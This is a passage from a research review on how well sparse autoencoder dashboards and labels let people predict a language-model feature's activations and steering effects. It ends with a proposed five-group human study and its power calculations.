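Many features have less readable lists. One feature in an early layer of a smaller Gemma 2 model promotes "W", "all", "N" and "S", among others, and none of its scores is above 0.58. Liu and Deng counted the features whose top tokens have similar spellings, are close together in the model's representation, and stand out clearly from the rest. On average across layers, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met all three conditions. In Llama 3.1, almost none did in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose, but when a language model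 judged the lists without seeing their classification, its judgments mostly matched theirs.

Automatic labels are easier to read, but two labels for the same feature can differ in meaning. The "dashboard" feature is labeled both "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" and "dashboard". Only the second label suggests that the feature would respond to a sentence about a car's dashboard.

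In one of Neuronpedia's labeling methods, the language model is given 24 tokens around each top activation, the most strongly activating token, and the ten most promoted tokens. Its examples therefore come from the top of the activation range, as they do for many human readers. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the site's labels vary substantially in reliability. Before using the labels as training data, they had a language model filter out those that were too vague or that the examples did not support.

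A label can also fail to show exactly what a feature responds to, even when readers can see the example texts. Google DeepMind (2025) illustrated its Gemma Scope 2 tools with a feature for "online scams and fraudulent emails". The highlighted phrases include "Nigerian Prince", "defrauding" and "spot a scam". The feature might respond to scam emails or to any text that discusses scams, and anyone using it to detect fraud would need to know which.

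Readers can investigate such questions with the text box, but a failed attempt can be hard to interpret. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built a similar dashboard for text classifiers. They point out that a snippet copied from the display into the box may produce different activations, because words outside the snippet can influence the feature.

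Kerrigan and colleagues had five PhD students explore a model with the dashboard for 30 minutes each, then interviewed them. The students commonly asked to see the whole text, and some complained that they could not reproduce the behavior of some features. They liked the tool overall, but the study did not measure whether their ideas about the features were correct.

### Early evidence from neurons

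Researchers knew before these dashboards existed that top texts could mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) took several datasets and looked at the sentences in each that most activated individual neurons of BERT, an early language model. A neuron's top sentences could suggest a clear concept in one dataset and a different concept in another.

Part of the reason is that each dataset covers only a narrow range of English sentences, so the sentences that activate the neuron most can share a feature that has little effect on it. The same thing happened with directions that combine several neurons. Readers can't detect this problem from a dashboard that uses only one dataset, and none of the later studies below repeats the comparison between datasets.

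In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations of neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its explanation, and the score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations. Human contractors also wrote explanations as a baseline, and both kinds scored poorly in absolute terms. Because a model made the predictions even when people wrote the explanations, this baseline doesn't show how well people would have predicted the activations.

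### One author's ratings

Bricken and colleagues compared autoencoder features with neurons by having a co-author, Adam Jermyn, rate both without knowing which was which. They thought earlier work had relied too heavily on top-activating examples, which can make a polysemantic neuron appear to have a single meaning, so they sampled examples from 11 evenly spaced intervals of the activation range. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

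For each one, he formed an interpretation from all the intervals and the promoted tokens. He then gave points for four things:

- his confidence in the interpretation (up to 3 points)
- how specific it was (up to 3)
- how well the highlighted tokens fitted it (up to 5)
- how well the promoted tokens fitted it (up to 3)

The median feature interval scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The interpretations fit intervals with stronger activations better.

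The difference between features and neurons is so large that another rater would probably have found it too. But the ratings measure coherence rather than prediction, because Jermyn had already seen the passages when he judged whether they fitted his interpretation. Six of the rubric's 14 points are for a confident, specific interpretation, whether or not it is correct, and Jermyn had helped write the rubric.

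In the same study, the language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron from texts that activated it, then used the explanation to predict activations on new texts. Its predictions were much better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge whether a feature or neuron promotes a given token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

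### Finding the passage that does not belong

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested readers with a task called intruder detection. The reader sees five passages of 32 tokens each and has to pick the intruder, the one that does not activate the feature. The other four activate it at similar strengths. Random guesses are right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose consider it an advantage that readers don't have to describe the feature in words, because a person may recognize a pattern without being able to state it briefly.

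The two researchers did the task themselves, on 56 features from a small language model. Their accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% on passages with the strongest activations. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but still well above chance.

Intruder detection is closer to prediction than Jermyn's ratings are, because the feature's actual response determines the correct answer. However, the intruder comes from texts that activate other features, so it will often be about a different subject. A reader who knows only that a feature has something to do with ships can identify a passage about cooking as the intruder, but may not know which passages about ships activate the feature.

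The highlighting may also reveal the intruder. In the other four passages it marks the tokens that activate the feature, but in the intruder it marks random tokens. Random marks might look out of place even to someone who can't tell what the other passages have in common. Marking tokens in the intruder that activate some other feature would remove this clue.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the task, and its scores for the 56 features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The researchers generally did better than Claude, so Claude's success doesn't seem to depend on patterns too complicated for people to see.

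In another version, all five passages activated the feature, and the language model Llama 3.1 had to find the one that did so at a different strength. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, Llama was right 51% of the time. Strongly activating passages therefore often share something that weakly activating ones lack. Someone who studies only the top passages may learn a narrower pattern than the one that activates the feature.

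Paulo and Belrose also tried an automated score, similar to the Machine Interpretability Score, that uses a small model to measure the similarity between passages. Its correlation with the researchers' own results was only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude. The small model compares whole passages and probably can't use the highlighting, while a text feature may depend on a single word. Overall similarity therefore seems a less useful shortcut for text than for photographs, although a larger similarity model might do better.

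### Predicting activation from a label

The experiment most like the forced-choice experiments on vision models is in *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Annotators read a label for a feature, then two passages, and choose the passage they think activates the feature. One passage activates it strongly, while the other is similar in meaning but does not activate it at all.

Three people judged 50 features each, using labels from five sources. Neuronpedia's default labels come from GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model, and the site also offers labels from stronger GPT and Claude models. Activation Oracles are language models that other researchers trained to answer questions about activations. SAEExplainer is He and colleagues' own system. They trained it to prefer labels that enable another model to write text that activates the feature.

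| Source of the label | Average correct out of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 31.00 | 62% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 63% |
| Stronger GPT model | 37.33 | 75% |
| Stronger Claude model | 40.67 | 81% |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 87% |

With the default labels, people did only moderately better than guessing. They scored 25 points higher with the best labels, a difference unlikely to be due to chance even with just 150 judgments per source. SAEExplainer's six-point lead over Claude could easily be due to chance. Since people predicted the features fairly well from good labels, many of the errors with the default labels must be due to the labels.

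In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 labeled a Llama 3.1 feature as responding to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence written to match that label did not activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's label was film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence with several such titles activated the feature four times as strongly as any text in Neuronpedia's records. "Hates" is a third-person verb, so GPT-5's label probably fit the top-activating texts but was far too broad.

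The experiment tests labels without the rest of the dashboard. People who also saw the activating passages might have noticed that all of them were film titles. He and colleagues report no scores for people without a label, so it's unclear how well people could have done from the passages alone.

Writing a text that strongly activates a feature requires more precise knowledge of the feature than choosing between two given texts. He et al. had a language model write ten sentences from each label, then counted how many reached at least half of the feature's highest recorded activation. Depending on the model and layer, 16% to 38% of the sentences written from the default labels reached this threshold, compared with 27% to 58% of those written from SAEExplainer's labels.

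### Features that stay silent on similar texts

A reader can correctly identify what the displayed passages have in common and still make a wrong prediction, because the feature may not activate on every text of that kind. For example, the Arabic feature often does not activate on the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature is active instead.

Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time, so a broad "math" feature may not activate on algebra if a narrower "algebra" feature is active. The top passages for the math feature do not show this gap.

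Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such gaps are. For each feature, they collected 15 activating passages, ten of them from the top of the feature's activation range. A language model then wrote ten similar passages without using a label for the feature. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it.

The main test started with 10,000 features from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2. Removing unsuitable ones left 2,061. Of these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, so their pages would presumably look convincing. But 82 of the 1,347 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth.

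Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The number is large, since 82 out of 10,000 sampled features would mean about 8,000 in the whole autoencoder, but it is a small share of the interpretable features. Ten passages also give only a rough estimate of a feature's sensitivity. A feature that responds to 70% of such texts would score 0.5 or lower about 15% of the time.

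Low sensitivity could also mean that the language model had written poor imitations. To check this, human annotators (one of them an author) compared 102 passages with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each passage came from.

| Passage | Number | Annotators' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| New passage that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% indistinguishable from the examples |
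| Real activating passage | 24 | 83% indistinguishable |
| Passage written for a different feature | 16 | All unrelated or only weakly related |

This is good evidence that a dashboard can lead a careful reader to a wrong prediction. Someone who can't distinguish a new passage from the displayed ones would presumably expect it to activate the feature, and these passages did not. The researchers chose the 62 passages because they didn't activate the feature, so the ratings don't show how often readers would be misled.

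Average sensitivity, which gives a better idea of the frequency, was between 0.85 and 0.87 for autoencoders of this size, so most new passages did activate the features. But this figure may be too favorable, because Tian and colleagues counted any activation as a success, however weak. They also excluded features that were active too rarely, or that often stopped responding when the passages were cut to about 20 tokens. In the largest autoencoders, these rules removed up to 79% of the features.

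Sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders. Those with about 65,000 features averaged 0.92 to 0.94, several points higher than those with a million. The same trend appeared in tests of seven autoencoder designs. A larger autoencoder can divide a topic among more features. The passages that activate each feature may then be more alike, but more texts on the same topic may fail to activate it.

### Prediction from a dashboard alone

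A December 2026 search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study in which people used only a language-model feature's dashboard to predict its activation on new text. No one in the human tests described above was asked to predict the effect of steering.

He and colleagues ran a steering test with a language model as the judge instead of a human reader. They amplified one feature and, separately, two random ones, and collected the text that the steered model wrote each time. The judge picked which of the three sets of text matched the first feature's label, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. It was right 33% to 69% of the time with Neuronpedia's default labels and 38% to 77% with SAEExplainer's, depending on the model and layer.

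In a middle layer of the largest model, no source of labels did better than 40%. Yet about half the time, sentences written from the same SAEExplainer labels activated that layer's features more strongly than unrelated sentences did. For the other sources, the figure was 27% to 47%. Liu and Deng argue that a description based on activating texts does not specify what changes in the model when someone activates or suppresses the feature. A reader could therefore know quite well which texts activate a feature and still be unable to predict the effect of steering it.

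## Testing a dashboard by prediction

Experimenters could test dashboards much as they test feature visualizations, by having people study a feature's page and then predict how the feature responds to new text. The vision experiments give some idea of what to expect, but they used neurons and photographs rather than sparse features and written passages, so the results could differ.

### Real examples as a baseline

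People predicted a unit's response to photographs better after seeing other photographs than after seeing synthetic images. Real passages should have the same advantage, because they share the style and subjects of the text a dashboard reader wants to make predictions about. Synthetic examples are also weaker for text, because a program can alter pixels a little at a time but has to swap whole words or word pieces, and the resulting text is usually hard to read.

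Comparing real examples with fluent text from a language model is a stronger test than comparing them with unreadable text. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) makes this comparison for automatic labeling. The same model wrote labels from the 16 real passages that activated a feature most strongly and, separately, from the 16 strongest of 64 generated texts. It refused far more often when the texts were generated. Among the rarest quarter of features, 128 had usable results from real passages, but only 97 of these also had usable results from generated text. This favors real examples, at least when a model is the reader.

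Real passages may be the best examples available and still help people less than photographs did, mainly because people can take in photographs at a glance. In the occlusion experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants needed only about 4 to 9 seconds per trial, even with nine reference images on the screen. Nine passages of 32 tokens take about a minute to read, and the reader has to remember the early ones while reading the rest. Matching by overall similarity also seems to work less well for text.

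### Contrast when most text is silent

Borowski and colleagues found that people made better predictions when they also saw images that activate a unit weakly. Weakly activating text examples should help readers too, by showing them which of their ideas about a feature are too broad. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses this contrast to label neurons in vision models automatically. It pairs each strongly activating image with a similar image that activates the neuron only weakly, and a model then describes what the strongly activating images contain that the others lack. The resulting labels were more specific.

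However, sparse features have no natural set of opposites. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports that less than 0.01% of relevant contexts activate a given feature, so a random passage that doesn't activate it is almost uninformative. Someone who suspects that a feature responds to legal contracts could learn a lot if it doesn't activate on a lease, but learns nothing if it doesn't activate on a recipe.

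The silent texts must therefore closely match the activating ones to provide a useful contrast. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds such texts by looking for passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. A language model can also write them, as in the sensitivity tests by Tian and colleagues, but people could not distinguish most of those silent texts from real activating ones. If readers can't see the difference, they may learn only that the feature is unreliable, which is useful to know but won't help them choose between two similar passages.

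### From strong activation to weak

In the vision experiments, accuracy fell sharply when the query images activated the unit less strongly. There is similar evidence from experiments on text, with language models in place of people. Paulo and colleagues had a model write labels for more than 500 features, either from the top examples alone or from examples across the activation range. A second model used each label to classify 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 that did not.

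Labels based on top examples were better at ruling out passages that didn't activate the feature, but they missed more of the passages that did, especially those that activated it weakly. Labels based on the whole range of activations covered more of the feature's behavior but were sometimes too broad to be useful. Human readers may face the same tradeoff.

Highlighting could reduce this problem for text. Participants in the matching task saw whole photographs and had to guess which part mattered, whereas a dashboard marks the exact words. A feature that responds strongly to "lease" in one passage and weakly in another may look consistent to someone who sees the word marked in both.

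"Moderate activation" also needs a different definition for sparse features. The harder vision tasks defined their levels as percentiles of all activations. A sparse feature's activation is usually still zero at the 99th percentile, so a test on text has to define its levels among the nonzero activations and treat zeros separately.

### Predicting interventions

In the occlusion experiment, reference images only slightly improved people's predictions of the effect of covering part of a photograph. An experiment that deletes words from text might give the same result, because people can often guess from a passage alone which words matter to its meaning.

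But the display may help more with text than with photographs. A highlighted word can reappear exactly in a new passage, whereas a patch of a photograph never does. Text also lacks the large central object that let people do fairly well without references, which may leave more room for the display to help.

Amplifying a feature is a different kind of intervention, and nobody tested it in the vision experiments. There are good reasons to expect that activating texts will be a poor guide to its effects. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features in two Gemma 2 models two scores:

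- The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes.
- The output score measures how much more likely the model becomes to produce a promoted token when someone amplifies the feature.

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Input scores were highest in early layers and output scores in late ones, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

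One early feature activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A late feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it made the model write about hair, although none of its top activating tokens are words for hair. Someone who knew only the activating texts might well predict the wrong continuation in both cases.

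Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature, which makes a model produce words related to reputation, though the texts that activate it have no simple description. Features whose labels predicted activation well tended to have slightly less predictable effects on the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the related point that a feature with a stronger statistical association does not necessarily have a larger effect when someone intervenes on it.

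So the finding that displays add little is more likely to carry over to amplification than to deleted words.

### Five displays for the same questions

To find out, experimenters could randomly assign people to five groups that answer the same questions after seeing different information about each feature.

| Group | Information about each feature |
|---|---|
| No display | None |
| Top examples | The 20 passages that activate it most |
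| Full range | 20 passages, five from each quarter of the nonzero activations |
| Range and silent texts | 12 passages from across the range and 8 closely matched silent ones |
| Label only | One sentence |

All three groups that see passages get 20 of them, so no group can score better because it saw more passages. But the passages that don't activate the unit replace some that do. If including them doesn't help, the reason may be that readers needed the activating passages they replaced.

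The pages highlight the words that activate the feature. In passages where the feature is inactive, a different mark can show the word where a reader would expect it to activate. The pages leave out the list of promoted tokens because it could give away the answer to the question about amplification. Another group could see only that list.

A strong language model should write the label from the same 20 passages that the full-range group sees. Otherwise, a difference between that group and the group given the label could come from the choice of passages. The choice of labeling model also matters, because people's accuracy in the test by He and colleagues depended on which system had written the labels.

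The features should be a random sample, but some will activate too rarely to use. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through a Gemma 2 model, about 30% of the features in a large autoencoder were active no more than 200 times, and half of those were never active. The experimenters should report how many features they left out, since the results will apply only to features that activate more often.

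Twenty passages of 32 tokens take about two minutes to read. If each of 20 questions were about a different feature, a participant would spend 40 minutes just reading the displays. Asking four questions about each of five features reduces the reading to about ten minutes, but answers about the same feature are likely to resemble each other.

### Questions about activation

For the basic question, participants see two new passages without highlighting and choose the one that activates the feature. The active passage is drawn from one of four activation levels, ranging from the feature's strongest to its weakest. The other passage doesn't activate the feature but covers the same topic, ideally by coming from the same article, so participants can't identify the answer by topic alone.

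Several precautions matter here:

- The displays and questions should use separate documents, as in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.
- The experimenters should run each passage through the model exactly as participants see it, because cutting a text short can silence a feature.
- Most silent passages should be real text. If a language model wrote them all, participants could learn to recognize its style.

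The harder vision tasks left open whether people learn only what activates a unit most or get a vague idea of its whole range. A few extra pairs could settle this. Suppose a feature's maximum activation is 10. A pair with activations of 10 and 5 has the same gap as a pair with activations of 5 and 0. People who know only what activates the feature most should do much better on the 10-and-5 pair, while people with a vague idea of the whole range should do about equally well on both, if the two passages are as similar in one pair as in the other.

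### Deleting a word and amplifying a feature

For the deletion question, participants see one activating passage with two words underlined and choose the word whose deletion would lower the feature's activation more. A program finds the correct answer by deleting each word in turn and recording the highest activation left anywhere in the passage.

The question may be too easy if one of the two words is the one the feature is active on. For example, if a feature responds to "the" in mathematical prose, anyone who has seen the display will expect deleting "the" to stop the activation. Asking whether "theorem" or "yesterday" matters more would test whether the reader has understood the context. Both words should come before the active one, because these models process text from left to right and later words can't affect the activation. They should also be similar in length and frequency, or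 people may choose the more striking word.

For the amplification question, participants see a neutral opening, such as "In my experience," and two possible continuations of equal length. They choose the one that becomes more likely when someone amplifies the feature. The score for each continuation is the change in its log-probability:

change = log p(continuation | feature amplified) − log p(continuation | feature unchanged)

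The correct answer is the continuation with the larger change. It may not be the more probable one, because an ordinary phrase can remain more likely than a strange one even after amplification.

The effect of amplifying a feature can depend on the strength of the amplification. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of a small Qwen model whose top texts suggest the label "AI self-disclaimer". On questions about its identity, the model gave disclaimers 87.5% of the time without amplification. At a medium strength it sometimes wrote like a contemplative philosopher, and at double that strength the disclaimers disappeared. A reader who relied on the label would have expected amplification to produce more disclaimers.

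Such reversals may be uncommon. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features of the Qwen model and found no other reversal in which the text stayed coherent, though they note that the model's output was often incoherent at the relevant strengths.

Adding the same amount to every feature would not make the questions comparable, because some features affect the output much more than others. Paulo and colleagues instead measure strength by how far an intervention moves the model's predictions:

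strength = average of D(p_amplified ‖ p_unchanged)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The average is over many prompts. The experimenters can adjust the amplification of each feature until this average reaches the same value for every feature, low enough that the model still writes coherently.

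Each feature also needs to be tested with several openings. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the effect of steering varied from prompt to prompt and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended. According to *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), earlier work offered no way to tell in advance which features have stable effects, so the experimenters would have to measure stability for each feature. If a feature's effect changes with every opening, a low score reflects the feature more than the display.

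### Measuring usefulness

The usefulness of a display is the accuracy it adds:

usefulness = accuracy with the display − accuracy without it

If people answer 72% of the questions correctly with top examples and 58% without any display, the top examples raise accuracy by 14 percentage points. A negative difference means that the display misleads people. By the same measure, synthetic images raised accuracy by about 7 points in the occlusion experiment.

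The experiment needs a group without a display because people who guess do not always get 50% right. They may notice that activating passages contain rarer words, or that one underlined word carries more of the meaning. Such clues will vary, so the experimenters should calculate usefulness separately for each type of question and each activation level.

Subtracting the baseline is fair when comparing displays, because every group answers the same questions and so has the same baseline. If top examples raise accuracy by 14 points and the full range raises it by 19, the difference of 5 is the difference in accuracy between the two groups. Subtraction can be unfair when baselines differ, as they did between networks in the elimination experiment, so comparing deletion questions with amplification questions would still require some allowance.

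### How many people it would take

Suppose the experimenters want to distinguish an accuracy of 72% from one of 77%. They use the usual 5% significance level and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If all the answers were independent, the number needed in each group would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [0.72 · 0.28 + 0.77 · 0.23] / 0.05² ≈ 1,190

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The brackets contain the variance of a single answer in each group, and 0.05 is the difference to detect.

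Answers from the same person are not independent, because some people are more careful or more skilled than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's answers are. With m answers per person, the required number of answers is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 answers per person and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95. Each group then needs about 2,300 answers, or 116 people, and the five groups need 580 people in total.

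A pilot study should check the assumed correlation of 0.05, particularly if people answer several questions about the same feature. A correlation of 0.10 would raise the required sample to 173 people per group.

These figures are for one type of question and one comparison between displays. Testing all three types on separate people would take 1,740 participants. If the experimenters plan four comparisons and lower the significance level to 1.25% to allow for this, each group needs 165 people instead of 116. Results for a single activation level are also less precise, because each level gets only a quarter of the answers. With 116 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about 8 points at a single level, but not differences of 5 points.

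Colin and colleagues paid about $16 an hour. At that rate, 580 half-hour sessions would cost around $4,600, before fees and replacements for careless participants. A research group could afford this, but the study would be much larger than the existing tests on text, which used two or three readers and about 50 features.

### Allowing for differences between features

Recruiting more people doesn't help if they all judge the same few features. A display may be very useful for one feature and useless for another, so the average depends on which features are in the sample.

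Scores vary a great deal between vision units. In a pilot by Zimmermann and colleagues, scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. Colin and colleagues repeatedly drew 30 units from a pilot set of 80, and the average score had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across draws. This implies a standard deviation of about 10 points between units.

If all groups judge the same features, a feature that is hard for everyone lowers every group's score and mostly cancels out when the groups are compared. Variation across features in one display's advantage over another still affects the comparison. Nobody has measured this variation for text, but if its standard deviation were 10 points, it would add 0.10² divided by the number of features to the variance of the estimated difference. With 116 people per group, the power to detect an average difference of 5 points would then be as follows.

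| Features tested | Power |
|---|---|
| 20 | 42% |
| 50 | 59% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 400 | 77% |

A study with fewer than 32 features would not reach 80% power however many people took part, while one with 100 features would need about 170 people per group. Spreading the questions over a few hundred features is therefore better than measuring 20 precisely, unless the aim is to learn about those 20.

### Language models as participants

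A language model could answer all these questions for far less money. Paulo and colleagues estimated that having an open model classify passages from labels would cost about $600 for 100,000 features. Models also agree fairly well with people on related tasks, including the intruder task on text.

Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well labels fitted passages. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the scores from that classification task, and 0.69 with those from a similar task in which the model judges whether the right words are marked. But people could compare the labels with the text, so they weren't making predictions.

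A model and a person can also agree about which features are easy but differ in which display helps them most. Both might predict the Arabic feature well and a vague feature badly, while only the model does better when shown weak activations. To justify replacing people, a model would have to reproduce the differences between the five groups, including the score without a display, because a display can add less to the score of a model that already guesses better from the passages alone.

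The results could also depend on how the experimenters set up the model. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that pipeline design choices account for most of the variation in automated interpretability scores. The experimenters would need to try several models and prompts and check that the displays rank in the same order each time.

Even if a model passed these tests, its predictions could show how much usable information the display contains, but not how well people use it. A model can compare all 20 passages without getting tired or forgetting the early ones, so its results would not show whether a longer display is worth a person's time. They also would not show whether people misread the highlighting, settle on an idea after three passages, or feel confident when they are wrong. If the model predicts well and people do not, the information is there but the display presents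 it badly. If neither predicts well, the display may lack the information.

Models are useful alongside human participants because they can check thousands of questions for unintended clues and help choose which displays to test on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) similarly suggests using models that simulate people to generate ideas for further human studies. Using models alone is easiest to justify when a model is the intended reader, for example when it reads activating texts to label features automatically. The model's accuracy is then what we want to measure, so we do not need human scores to validate it.
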